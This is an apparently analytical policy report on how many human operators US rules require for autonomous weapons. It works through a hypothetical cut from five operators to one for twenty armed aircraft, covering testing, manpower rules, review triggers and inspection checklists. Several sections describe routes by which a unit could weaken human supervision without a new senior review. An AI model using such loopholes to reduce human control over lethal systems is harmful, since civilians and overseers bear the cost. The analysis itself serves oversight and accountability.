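The department can use simulators to test the unit's plan for a lone operator with twenty aircraft, or fly the aircraft over a range with dummy weapons and target vehicles. With either method, testers can time how long an operator takes to judge a target, measure how the aircraft's attacks bunch together, and run the same mission with one, two and five operators. They can also run the performance test described earlier, with buses as the wrong targets.

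A failure would be strong evidence against the plan. If an operator in a quiet simulator, warned that a test is under way, can judge only two of 12 targets before the deadline, the operator is unlikely to do better in combat. A success would be weaker evidence. If the operator stops the attacks on all 20 wrong targets in a test, and the trials are independent, testers can be 95% confident only that the operator would miss fewer than about 14% of wrong targets. To show with the same confidence that the operator misses fewer than 1%, they would need about 300 wrong targets and no misses.

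Including that many wrong targets also makes the test less realistic, because an operator who sees ten buses an hour will look for buses. In combat the aircraft might choose correctly for weeks, and the operator may have learned to trust them by then. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the difficulty as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by "one minute of panic". Testers could schedule some long shifts with only one or two mistakes, which would be more realistic but would produce very little data per hour.

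The choice of test operators also matters. Experts like the OFFSET commanders would make the plan look better than it would be with ordinary crews, and poorly trained operators would make it look worse. Before a 2006 test of new Patriot software, crews completed the scheduled training without reaching its performance goals, and the test then produced mistakes like those of 2003. It is hard to tell from such a result how much the design was to blame and how much the training was. In its report for fiscal 2010, DOT&E wrote that Patriot's complexity "has exceeded the current operator capabilities and training".

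Questionnaires can't replace these measurements. Hawley found that testers regarded the operator's effect on performance as secondary and relied heavily on asking soldiers for their opinions, although people new to a system often don't know what they are missing. A lone operator who reports feeling comfortable with twenty aircraft may likewise not have noticed the attacks that went wrong. Testers would have to compare the operator's account with recordings of what each aircraft attacked.

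An exercise can't fully reproduce the stakes or surprises of combat. Nobody dies if the operator lets a mistaken simulated attack through, and no enemy escapes to fire on friendly troops if the operator aborts a good one. Real stakes could make an operator more careful or more hesitant, and it is difficult to predict which. Testers also choose the surprises, while a real enemy would look for ones they had not considered, such as decoys that make 12 aircraft pick targets at once. Hawley wrote in 2017 that Patriot crews still made errors like those of 2003 when tests departed from the script. A test of the unit's plan should therefore include events that neither the operator nor the people who wrote the training course have seen in advance.

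## Which other rules fix crew numbers

A test can show how many aircraft one operator can supervise, but someone must then use the result to set a crew number and find the people. Directive 3000.09 leaves this to other rules and cites none of the department's documents on manpower or human systems integration. Those documents still affect the unit through the aircraft contract, the service's flying manuals and the personnel budget. Most of them produce a planning figure or a ceiling. Those that set a minimum cover particular weapons, not the hypothetical aircraft.

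### Rules for designing the weapon

DoD Instruction 5000.95, issued in 2022, sets the procedures for human systems integration, the work on crews and training that programme managers must plan while developing a weapon. It does not set a number of operators. According to the Department of Defense's page on the subject, human systems integration aims to get the best performance from people and equipment together and to keep the cost of owning the weapon as low as possible.

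These aims can conflict. Operators cost money every year, so having one operator for twenty aircraft keeps costs down. The measured performance of that crew depends on whether the programme counts wrong attacks that nobody stopped, or only the vehicles the aircraft destroy.

Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, began to overhaul its acquisition system in November 2025. The human systems integration page, which carries the research office's new name, still cites Directive 5000.01, the basic acquisition directive, for the rule that human systems integration planning starts early in a programme. The requirement seems to have survived so far, but a system that aims to field weapons faster will leave less time for crew studies.

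Two military standards deal with operator workload more directly. Risser and Lacson (2015) list both in a briefing on human systems integration: MIL-STD-46855, on human engineering requirements, and MIL-STD-1472, on design criteria. Under the first, the manufacturer analyses the workload of each operator and of the whole crew, and compares it with the performance the weapon needs. The second, which the department updated in 2020, mostly covers equipment such as displays, alarms and controls. A manufacturer has to follow such a standard only as far as its contract cites it, so the evidence about crews can differ greatly between two similar drones.

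A workload analysis for the twenty aircraft could replace the most important guess in the earlier load calculation, that an operator needs 30 seconds to judge a target. But an analyst who studied one operator with four aircraft would learn little about how the same operator would handle twenty. The unit would need a new analysis, and these standards don't require it to commission one after the contract ends.

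The Aerospace Corporation's *Human Factors Engineering*, part of the non-profit adviser's guidance for space programmes, covers the number of people needed to run a system, whether operators have enough time to review information and decide, and measurements of mental workload and error rates. This kind of analysis can come close to a crew rule, because a contract that set a pass mark for those measurements would create a minimum standard for workload on that one system. Without a pass mark, the analysis is only a planning figure.

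### Rules for setting manpower

The Department of Defense's *Guidance for Manpower Management* (2005) bases manpower requirements on workload and directs the services to set them "at the minimum levels necessary" to accomplish the mission and meet performance objectives. This rule works more as a limit on crew size than as the guaranteed minimum a critic of the unit's plan would want. A commander who wants five operators therefore has to show why four are not enough.

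The rule also protects larger crews to some extent, because a crew that cannot meet the performance objectives is below the necessary level. If the service had set an objective of stopping four out of five wrong attacks, and the lone operator stopped only two, one operator would be too few. But the service writes the objectives, and if none of them covers stopping wrong attacks, the unit can call one operator the minimum necessary.

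Another sentence in the same directive helps the critic more. It requires changes to programmes, missions and functions to come before changes in manpower. In the hypothetical case only the crew changes, so the unit would be cutting people without first changing the job. The unit could answer that its new method of supervision is a change of function. That answer would be convincing if the service had already approved and tested the new method, but weak if the new method were just the old one with fewer people.

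A directive from 2005 is well past the department's ten-year mark, so anyone relying on these sentences should first check that they still stand.

The same policy calls for manpower estimates to support the main decisions in an acquisition programme. Officials use them to check whether the service can afford the people a weapon will need, and where appropriate they set goals to keep the programme within budget. In practice, this planning figure can become a maximum. If the service bought twenty aircraft on an estimate of one operator for all of them, assigning five operators would depart from the plan. Officials may not have prepared an estimate at all for a purchase as small as twenty cheap aircraft.

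DoD Instruction 1100.22 helps officials decide whether a job should go to a soldier, a civilian employee or a contractor, though its phrase "workforce mix" sounds as if it refers to crew size. *Optimizing Total Force Management*, by CNA, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, warns that this language can mislead, since the policy is more about choosing the right source of labour. The Department of Defense (2017) last amended the instruction in December 2017, and the Pentagon's procurement regulation still relies on it. Under *207.503 Policy*, officials must use the instruction to confirm that a contract does not hand over "inherently governmental" work, which only the government may do.

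The instruction therefore limits how the unit could fill the four empty seats. Deciding whether an armed aircraft may strike is very probably inherently governmental, so the unit couldn't hire a company to watch sixteen of the aircraft and press the abort button. The services may not agree on which jobs need someone in uniform. The Pentagon's personnel office asked the Institute for Defense Analyses to examine how differently they interpret "military essentiality", particularly in newer fields such as uncrewed systems. Whichever jobs the services reserve for people in uniform, the instruction sets no minimum or maximum number of aircraft per person.

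### The crew of an MQ-9

The MQ-9 Reaper is a large armed drone that a pilot and a sensor operator control from a ground station. The sensor operator runs the cameras and the laser that guides the missiles. Here the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023) does set a staffing floor, and the floor rises and falls with the phase of the flight:

- in non-critical phases, one current and qualified pilot is enough, and the sensor operator's seat may be empty above 2,000 feet
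- in critical phases, a qualified sensor operator or a supervised student must be in the seat, though a unit commander may name particular pilots who can sit there instead
- when the crew uses weapons or the laser, a qualified sensor operator, or one in training for the next qualification, must operate the laser

A similar rule would suit the twenty aircraft. One operator could watch them on the way to the area, when they cannot attack, and the other four could join before the aircraft begin to search. This would save most of the crew's time on long flights without leaving one operator to handle a dozen simultaneous attacks.

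The manual also partly limits crew workload. Unit commanders must ensure that crews focus on their flight duties and have no other tasks during the mission. If the same rule covered the hypothetical aircraft, a commander could not easily have the lone operator also watch ten unarmed scout drones, even though Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover such drones. The rule doesn't limit how many armed aircraft the operator's main duty may include, because it was written for a crew that flies one.

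Handovers are another problem for a crew of one. MQ-9 crews change one position at a time so that somebody is always monitoring the aircraft. On the older Predator, the new sensor operator sat down first and the new pilot followed (Aviation Today, 2017). With a single operator, the whole crew changes at once. The new operator would have to learn the position, fuel and recent targets of twenty aircraft from the only person who knew them, while that person was still supposed to be watching for mistakes. The unit would need to overlap shifts, with two operators present during each handover.

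The MQ-9 manual builds on the U.S. Air Force's general flying manual, *Flight Operations* (2022), which a standards catalogue lists as the current edition. The general manual applies to the department's two largest classes of drone, while small drones have their own manual. It also limits how long crews may be on duty and requires rest between duty periods. If the duty limit for the twenty aircraft were 12 hours, a unit flying round the clock would need at least 24 ÷ 12 = 2 operators a day for each console. This would set a minimum number of people but would not limit how many aircraft each of them watches, so the lone operator's plan would comply with two people a day.

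The Air Force can also lower the MQ-9 crew minimum fairly easily. It ranks each requirement from T-0, the hardest to waive, to T-3, the easiest. The rule on filling the sensor operator's seat in critical phases is T-3, and the rule on who operates the laser is T-2. Unless the manual names someone else, the director of operations at a major command (one of the service's large divisions) or the commander of Air Force forces in a theatre can waive its rules. The waiver leaves a record and should have an expiry date, and a theatre commander should notify Air Combat Command within 72 hours.

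### Two people for a nuclear weapon

The Department of Defense sets a minimum number of people for operations with nuclear weapons. Its *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), last amended in 2021, requires "at least two authorized persons" to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a safety rule for that weapon allows otherwise. The services may add stricter limits, but they can't change the safety rules on their own, which the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment approves. In the U.S. Air Force's version, the two-person rule is T-0, the tier for requirements that come from outside the service.

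The nuclear example shows that a department-wide policy can be a suitable place for crew numbers, which answers one argument for leaving them out of Directive 3000.09. The department put the nuclear number in a manual, which ranks below a directive but applies to every service. Officials could write "at least two operators" for some class of autonomous weapons in the same way.

The two-person rule would be a poor model for the unit's problem, however. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) explains that the rule exists so that a lone individual cannot carry out an incorrect act or an unauthorised procedure. It guards against a saboteur, a thief or one person's mistake with a weapon that is usually stationary, but it does not prevent overload. The Patriot crews of 2003 had two people in the van, and two operators watching twenty aircraft would satisfy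 the rule but be far too busy if 12 aircraft picked targets together.

Two other parts of the nuclear manual transfer better. Both people must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task, so a second person who doesn't understand the work does not count. For the aircraft, that condition would rule out an operator who has an abort button but no time to recognise a wrong target. Combatant commanders must also report significant changes in how they plan to use a nuclear weapon, so that a safety study group can determine whether the rules need to change. A similar rule for the aircraft would clearly cover a cut from five operators to one.

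Even around warheads, the department doesn't assume that more people means more safety. The rule just before the two-person requirement limits the total number of people to the minimum consistent with the operation, presumably because each extra person could damage or steal something. Units must therefore use at least two people, but no more than the operation needs. For autonomous weapons, manpower policy also pushes crew numbers down, but no rule sets a minimum.

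### The people available

A commander who wants five operators can have only as many as the service can supply. Congress sets end strength, the number of people each service may have at the end of the fiscal year. One stated purpose of *S. 4784* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027, is to prescribe these strengths. End strength caps a whole service but doesn't determine how the Air Force divides its people between drone squadrons and everything else. The Air Force decides that in its own budget, within whatever Congress has allowed.

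A crew rule requires more people than its wording suggests, because someone has to fill each seat on every shift. A console that runs around the clock all week needs 7 × 24 = 168 hours of work. If an operator works 40 hours a week, that is 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people, before allowing for leave and training. Five consoles for the twenty aircraft would need 21 people, and one console would need about five. The unit's plan would therefore free about 16 people, which would appeal strongly to a service that is short of people.

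The Air Force's experience with earlier drones suggests that the true number is even higher. In 2010 the service wanted to keep 65 uncrewed aircraft in the air at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Air Force works to instill ‘warrior culture’ in drone crews*. Based on its plane-to-crew ratios, officials estimated that it needed about 1,400 pilots and 1,100 sensor operators. That is about 38 people for each aircraft in the air, although only two of them sit at the controls at any moment. The service had 317 sensor operators, about 29% of what it needed.

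Plane-to-crew ratios of this kind are planning figures that a service uses to decide how many people to recruit and train. It can fall far short of them without breaking a rule. The Air & Space Forces Magazine article *Air Force RPA Pilots Facing Intense Ops Tempo, Long Road to Dwell*, written before the end of 2019, reported that Air Force staffing was much improved but uneven, with nearly 100% of drone pilot posts filled and closer to 80% of sensor operator posts.

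The same article indicates that the shortage hurt training. Colonel Julian Cheater, who commanded the drone wing at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, hoped to start taking crews out of combat to train by the end of 2019, and expected their readiness to improve considerably when he could. If a rule keeps combat missions fully crewed, a shortage will tend to reduce training instead. A minimum of five operators for the twenty aircraft could have the same effect. The unit might comply every night with tired people who had not practised a simultaneous attack for months, and they might stop fewer wrong attacks than two fresh operators would.

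### Project Agincourt and the new command

In the autumn of 2026 the Pentagon began to change who makes decisions about uncrewed systems. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" and a target date of 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Until then a small team called Project Agincourt is to prepare for it, led by Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. Hegseth also promised each military department new job specialties for people who work with autonomous weapons.

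The services still control crew numbers for now. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, Hegseth's memorandum of 30 September tells the office for uncrewed systems to coordinate with the services on manpower, requirements and force structure. The office can also recommend how to shift investment between the services. The military departments will probably keep most of the money for buying weapons and continue to run the programmes. "Coordinate" is a weak verb in Pentagon documents, so a service that wanted one operator for twenty aircraft would probably have to consult the office but would not need its consent.

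The Army acted first. On 1 October its acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, new autonomous units across aviation, armour, artillery and other branches, and larger career fields for people who operate uncrewed systems and robots. He also wanted the Army to speed up the fielding of autonomous fires and combat vehicles by fiscal 2028. The larger career fields should make operators easier to find, but they don't set crew sizes. They determine who the operators are and how they advance, so a soldier with the right specialty can still control twenty aircraft alone.

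West and Strasiser set the next deadlines in an internal memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). They were to direct the services on robotics career fields by 4 December, confer with Congress about the command's proposed powers by 31 December, and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. If Congress doesn't legislate in time, they wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

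A 19 October letter from the two men suggests how they would treat a crew dispute. According to MeriTalk, they promised that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems the department expands and which it cuts. Commanders in each region would choose their own mix of systems, and nobody would declare a system ready "on paper". Supporters of performance tests should welcome this because the unit could prove its plan or fail to, but an exercise that rewards targets destroyed per dollar will favour the smallest crew, which costs less in salaries while the aircraft attack just as often. The letter, as MeriTalk reported it, does not mention crew sizes or mistaken attacks.

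The new command could eventually take over decisions on crew size. Section 917 of the Senate committee's bill would authorise a similar command with its own budget line, dedicated career fields and authority over operational testing. The provision was only in the Senate version, and Congress may drop it. If it became law, one organisation could plan the crew, train it and test whether it is large enough. That would end the arguments between offices that now slow these decisions, but it would also remove people with no stake in the result from the process. The Pentagon's independent testing office could still review the results, though its staff has been smaller since 2025.

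### Who would sign the cut from five to one

Who must sign the unit's plan depends on which document, if any, specifies the 1:4 crew. The table assumes that the hypothetical unit belongs to the Air Force and that the service modeled its rules for the aircraft on those for the MQ-9.

| Where the 1:4 crew appears | Who has to agree to 1:20 |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, because it only reflects the number of consoles delivered | The unit's commander, by changing the roster |
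| The flying manual for the aircraft | The major command's director of operations, or the commander of Air Force forces in the theatre, for a temporary waiver; the office that owns the manual, for a lasting change |
| The aircraft's TTPs | The part of the service that publishes them |
| The aircraft's safety rules | The authority that issued the rules |
| The unit's authorised posts | The official who holds the service's manpower authority; during the budget year, the Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness coordinates on departures from the programmed numbers |

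The last row matters less than it seems to, because the manpower authority controls how many posts the unit has, while the commander decides who sits at the consoles on a given night. A commander who lends four of the unit's five operators to another squadron for a month abolishes no posts, and so has little reason under the manpower rules to ask anyone's permission. Those rules begin to constrain the service when it wants to stop paying for the four people.

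The commander's task is therefore easiest in the first row, where only the commander has to sign. The commander must still make that decision with the appropriate care required by Directive 3000.09, but no one else has to read the evidence before the night shift begins. Whether the three senior reviewers would also have to see the plan depends on what the directive requires after approval.

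## Cutting the crew after the weapon is approved

The unit can probably go from five operators to one without a new review by the three senior officials. The 2023 directive lists the changes that require one, and the number of operators is not among them. The best argument against the cut relies on a different paragraph, which requires combatant commanders to use the weapon in line with its testing, training and written methods. But the service can rewrite much of what that paragraph refers to.

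### Changes that require a new review

Paragraph 1.2.c(2) covers modified versions of an autonomous weapon that senior officials have already approved. The service must submit the new version if any of these differs substantially from before:

- the system's algorithms
- the sets of missions the service intends it for
- the environments it will operate in
- the sets of targets it will attack
- the countermeasures the service expects from an enemy

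The difference must also put the weapon "outside the scope of what was previously approved". Paragraph 4.1.a applies the same test to variants of an approved weapon. A version that meets the test needs both senior approvals again.

Under the unit's plan the software, the targets and the area stay the same, so an opponent would have to show that the missions or the countermeasures change. The directive does not define "mission sets", but "mission" normally means the job itself, which is still to destroy military vehicles in a marked area. An opponent could argue that a supervised attack and a mostly unsupervised one are different missions, because cutting the crew greatly changes how the unit attacks. When 12 aircraft pick targets at once, as in the earlier example, five operators sharing the work can judge ten targets in time, while a lone operator can judge only two.

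The argument about countermeasures is more inventive. An enemy who learns that only one person is watching has good reason to use decoys so that many attacks begin at once. This would help opponents of the cut only if the service expected the smaller crew to change the enemy's behavior. If the service had already planned for decoys, it could answer that nothing had changed.

Some of the directive's wording is looser. Paragraph 1.2.c introduces the weapons that need review with the word "include", which suggests that the list is incomplete. The flow chart leaves out the five kinds of change and refers only to a weapon that is "not substantially different from what was previously approved". The directive also takes its definition of "weapon system" from the department's military dictionary, whose definition has long included personnel. On this reading, twenty aircraft with one operator are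 a different weapon system from twenty aircraft with five.

However, the chart only illustrates the process, according to paragraph 4.3, so it probably can't widen the paragraphs it summarises. It also begins when somebody proposes a weapon for formal development or fielding. The unit's aircraft are already in operational use, and a new roster involves neither development nor fielding, so a review "before formal development" would make little sense.

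An opponent of the cut would have a much stronger case if the reviewers had written a limit of four aircraft per operator into their approval, though nothing requires them to do so. Under paragraph 4.1, a service can skip the review only if an earlier approval covers the weapon, and an approval limited to four aircraft per operator does not obviously cover twenty. The service could still argue that none of the five listed changes had occurred. But the limit would probably hold, because otherwise the reviewers could never attach a condition about crews.

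These rules also create an incentive to cut the crew without changing the software to compensate. If the unit tries to make its plan safer by having the software release attacks 30 seconds apart, so that one person can judge each target, it is changing the algorithms, and a substantial enough change requires a new senior review. Sending four operators elsewhere and leaving the software alone doesn't raise the question of whether a new review is needed.

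### Crew cuts that change the weapon's class

Cutting the crew can matter more for a weapon that was exempt from senior review. Paragraph 2.12.c requires combatant commanders to ensure that nobody, without specific approval, uses or modifies a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions.

The console that proposes twelve targets a minute is exempt because an operator approves every attack. If the unit halves the crew and the remaining operator can't keep up, someone may suggest letting attacks go ahead unless the operator cancels them. The smaller crew needs no approval, but the new setting does, because it makes the weapon autonomous. This change may be easy to make and hard to notice. According to Just Security, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. For those weapons, a unit might only need to give the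 crew a new instruction.

The exemptions for defensive weapons depend on operator supervision, so they arguably imply a minimum of one operator. If a base left its automatic launcher on overnight with nobody at the console, its commander would struggle to claim an exemption, unless the exemption were interpreted as depending only on the launcher's design.

### The best argument against the cut

Paragraph 2.12.a requires combatant commanders to use these weapons consistently with their design, testing, certification, operator training, doctrine, TTPs and approval. If the TTPs for the twenty aircraft give each operator no more than four, a commander who has one operator run all twenty violates the directive. The directive makes that limit binding even though it comes from a low-level document, so someone opposing the cut doesn't have to show that the weapon has changed or that one operator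 is too few for "appropriate" judgment.

The paragraph binds combatant commanders, who run operations, so it has less force while the unit trains at home under its own service. The last item on its list is also narrow. The full phrase is "approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon systems", which a commander could read as referring only to the weapon's class, and the aircraft remain autonomous whatever the size of the crew.

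The most obvious way around the paragraph is to change the TTPs. The military departments write them and must review them periodically, so revisions are routine. The senior officials checked the original TTPs before fielding, but the directive does not require the service to send them a later version or repeat the demonstration. Once the service has changed 1:4 to 1:20 and retrained the operator, a commander who follows the TTPs will use the new ratio.

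Special Operations Command could cut the crew even more easily. Its commander is a combatant commander, bound by paragraph 2.12.a, and is also one of the officials responsible under the directive for developing TTPs for autonomous weapons. The same person could therefore approve the new method and then comply with it.

Testing is harder to get around, because the service can't revise a past test. If every test used five operators for twenty aircraft, the opponent can argue that using one operator will be inconsistent with the testing until the service runs another test. The unit could answer that "consistent" doesn't mean identical, since forces regularly use weapons in conditions that no test reproduced. That answer is reasonable for a cut from five operators to four, which gives each person five aircraft. It is much weaker for a cut to one, because tests with four aircraft per operator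 provide almost no evidence about whether a person watching twenty can stop a wrong attack. The paragraph doesn't specify where between those two cases the inconsistency begins.

Outsiders can seldom check whether a crew has been cut after approval, because the department does not publish its approvals and can change doctrine without public notice. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the latest publicly available joint targeting publication dates from 2018, although the department revised it in September 2024 and April 2026. Earlier editions appeared online, sometimes after freedom of information requests. If the department no longer releases its general targeting doctrine, it is unlikely to release the tactics, techniques and procedures for one type of aircraft.

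Other officials in the department may hear about the cut before the reviewers do. The new office for uncrewed systems coordinates with the services on manpower and force structure, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), but the directive gives that office no part in the senior review.

### Monitoring after fielding

Paragraph 2.9.b(3) of the directive also requires the military departments, after troops start using a weapon, to monitor whether changes to "the system design or operational environment" call for more testing. Paragraph 3.d gives the same duty to whichever part of the Defense Department owns the weapon. A service could fulfill both duties without recording a cut from five operators to one, because the aircraft and the battlefield would be unchanged.

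Paragraph 3.c requires testers, after the initial operational trials, to check that later changes to the system have not degraded its "critical safety features" and to look for new operating states. The glossary defines operating states as variables that reflect the status of the system. The abort button still works, so the unit could argue that no safety feature has degraded. But if the console originally allowed each operator only four aircraft and a technician had to raise the limit to twenty, the opponent could call that a new operating state. The testing office could then direct additional tests.

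The fielding criteria are worded more broadly. Before approving a weapon, the senior officials must check that the service has a way to spot and "address" any change in the battlefield, the data or the weapon's "use" that might lead to failures. A crew cut is a change in use, and an overloaded operator's mistake counts as a cause of failure, so monitoring that ignored crew size would be hard to defend. However, "address" could mean new tests, more training or a note in a file, and it does not require going back to the senior officials. The criterion also doesn't cover weapons exempt from the senior review.

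Monitors would also have to count the wrong attacks that get through, which requires someone to review recordings of the attacks that nobody stopped. In the earlier invented figures, aborted attacks fall from four in every 100 to two after the cut, while wrong attacks that get through rise from one to three. A monitor who counts only aborted attacks may conclude that the software has improved.

It is uncertain who would do that work. Paragraph 3.c makes data collection depend on direction from the testing office, DOT&E. The office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of programmes on a faster acquisition route. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reported that by February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes. The services must still test and monitor the others, but an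 independent office is less likely to ask for data on them.

The Government Accountability Office's October 2026 report suggests that many projects need monitoring. Six of the ten project officials it surveyed had identified risks in using their systems in an operational environment, according to KJZZ. The responsible AI tenets encourage monitoring, but Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that they come from a memo and not a department instruction. For autonomous weapons, however, the directive requires monitoring. The Pentagon agreed to define the responsibilities of its AI oversight office more clearly and to address its staff shortage, but it had done neither by 22 October.

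### The counter-drone memorandum

The department recently used a different test for repeating a review. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approvals for counter-drone weapons, which the department released on 2 October. According to the department's release, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the services may not repeat a weapon's safety review for the same configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk".

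An opponent of a crew cut could use this test more easily than the directive's, because it depends on risk instead of a list of changes. Cutting five operators to one is arguably a material change. Showing a "new risk" is harder. Five operators could already miss a wrong target, so the service could argue that the cut increases an old risk without creating a new one. The opponent could answer that at 1:20 whole groups of attacks go ahead with nobody looking, which is different in kind from an occasional lapse.

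The memorandum is also meant to prevent repeat reviews, so officials will probably decide doubtful cases against holding another one. They must treat delay as an operational risk. Anyone who refuses a request must send a signed explanation to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the department's counter-drone work. If an official doesn't act within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office. An official worried about a one-person crew would therefore have to defend a refusal in writing under time pressure.

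The memorandum doesn't apply to the twenty aircraft, which hunt vehicles, and it leaves the rules on operational use unchanged. It matters for the automatic weapons that protect bases from drones, because many of them qualify for the defensive exemptions from senior review. For those weapons, the safety review may be the best chance for anyone outside the unit to question the size of the crew.

According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, once one service has cleared a configuration, a use case or a test result, others facing the same threat must also use its documents to speed up their own approvals. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the task force will keep a shared collection of hazard assessments and approved risk-reduction measures. Suppose the Army clears a base defence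 gun on the assumption that two people operate it. If its hazard assessment lists the second person as a safety measure, an Air Force base that uses one operator can't easily claim the same configuration. If the Army never recorded the assumption, the Air Force may reuse the approval with only one operator.

One of the memorandum's principles, however, is that buying or delivering a system doesn't count as a success until operators can use it lawfully and safely, which depends on having the right personnel and training. A safety official could cite this principle in a written refusal, although it doesn't specify a number of operators.

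Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance dated 5 November. The reported corrections concern lawyers, not safety reviews. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the new copy removed references to a deputy general counsel, including a line about that official helping to coordinate a fielding review. Components now send completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser. The corrected copy also directs officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction".

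### What an inspector should ask for

An inspector who finds one operator watching twenty aircraft has to compare that crew with the documents that applied on that date to determine whether there was a breach.

| Document | What to look for | Finding that would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Rosters and console logs | How many aircraft each person watched, hour by hour | None alone, but the other checks depend on them |
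| Current and earlier TTPs, with dates | The number of aircraft per operator | A combatant command used a lone operator while the 1:4 version applied (2.12.a) |
| Training syllabus and certificates | The method the operator learned | The service certified the operator on the old method and never retrained them for the new one (2.9.b(7)) |
| Safety rules and rules of engagement | Any limit on aircraft or attacks per operator | The crew exceeded the limit (1.2.b) |
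| Senior approvals or waiver | The planned crew and any conditions | The weapon needed approval and had neither approval nor a waiver (1.2.c) |
| Written exemption decision | The exemption claimed and the supervision it assumed | The unit used the weapon outside the exemption without approval (2.12.c) |
| Test reports | Crew size, simultaneous attacks and wrong targets missed | The plan let through more unintended engagements than the department had accepted (1.2.a(1)) |
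| Software change log | Limits per console, the timing of attacks and automatic approval | The service didn't test the changes (2.9.b(2)), or changed the algorithms substantially without a new review (1.2.c(2)) |
| Monitoring plan and attack recordings | Whether anyone examines attacks that went ahead | The service had no monitoring (2.9.b(3) and 3.d) |
| Commander's record of the decision | Evidence about how a lone operator performs | The commander knew of serious overload and ignored it (1.2.b) |

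Some findings would suggest a breach without proving one. The absence of any test at 1:20 supports the argument from paragraph 2.12.a, but the unit can still dispute what "consistent" means. A missing exemption decision points to a breach of the acquisition rules, which must require that record. The inspector should also ask whether the service sought advice from the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group. Its advice isn't binding, but if the group warned about workload, the service could not easily claim that nobody had foreseen the problem.

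The quickest check is to compare the console logs with the dated versions of the TTPs. If a combatant command began using one operator on 1 March but the 1:20 method took effect on 1 June, the command was in breach for three months, and the inspector can show this without deciding what "appropriate" means.

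## Proposals to tighten or loosen the standard

The crew limits that an inspector could enforce against a unit come from documents that rank below the directive, most of which the service can rewrite. In 2026 the White House, Congress and UN negotiators all worked on new rules for autonomous weapons. None of the proposals made public by early December would limit how many weapons one person supervises, although negotiators reportedly dropped from the UN text a requirement that would have come close to doing so.

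### The update that the president ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive. In mid-August the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the edition of 25 January 2023. The Pentagon had not published an update by the end of September, and none had surfaced by early December.

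The 2023 text remains in force despite the missed deadline, because Trump told the Secretary to change the directive and did not change it himself. The memorandum also creates no rights enforceable in court, so nobody outside the government can sue over the delay.

The fiscal 2024 defence act requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so they may hear of a new text before the public does. Because the notice comes after the change, the committees can object to a looser rule on operators but cannot block it without legislation.

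The memorandum gives the drafters little guidance on operators. The update must support "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must fit the administration's wider AI policy. That policy calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a service short of people could easily describe a crew minimum as such a barrier. The policy also requires AI systems to be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability "to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to take corrective action as needed.

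That definition has no deadline. An opponent of the unit's plan might welcome it, because a lone operator who never sees ten of 12 attacks is not monitoring them. But a commander who reviews the recordings the next morning and grounds a faulty aircraft has monitored the outcome and corrected the problem, even if the aircraft has already hit a civilian lorry. If the drafters replaced the 2023 glossary's deadline for ending an engagement with this definition, the directive would lose the closest thing it has to a limit on workload.

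Two other passages in the update will matter most to the unit. The first is paragraph 2.12.a, which requires commanders to use a weapon consistently with its testing and TTPs. If the update drops TTPs from that paragraph, the directive will no longer require commanders to follow a 1:4 limit in the unit's TTPs. The second is the list of changes that require a new senior review. Adding the number of operators to that list would not set a minimum, but the service would have to justify to senior officials a cut from five operators to one.

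The memorandum also orders a yearly review of the directive, which is its first fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Yearly review weakens the government's argument that technology soon makes detailed rules obsolete. The department could correct a bad ratio within about a year, but it could drop a good one just as quickly, while a service may take several years to develop a weapon and train its crews.

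NSPM-11 could even remove a limit that a manufacturer had set, because it requires the government to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. Suppose the maker of the twenty aircraft sold them with a console that lets each person control only four. The console would probably be acceptable if the department knew about the limit and accepted it, but a contract that let the company shut down any console used for more than four aircraft would not be.

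The Pentagon has fought the AI company Anthropic over restrictions on how its models are used, though not over the number of operators. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company in February and March 2026, after it rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

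### Questions and suggestions from outside the Pentagon

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) sent the department six questions and asked for answers by 26 June. He wanted to know:

- how the update would prevent friendly fire
- whether adversaries planned to exploit autonomous weapons incidents to cost the United States its access to foreign bases
- how the department was balancing speed against the risk of enemy manipulation
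- what protected civilians in host countries
- whether the department had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory
- who was responsible for reducing civilian harm

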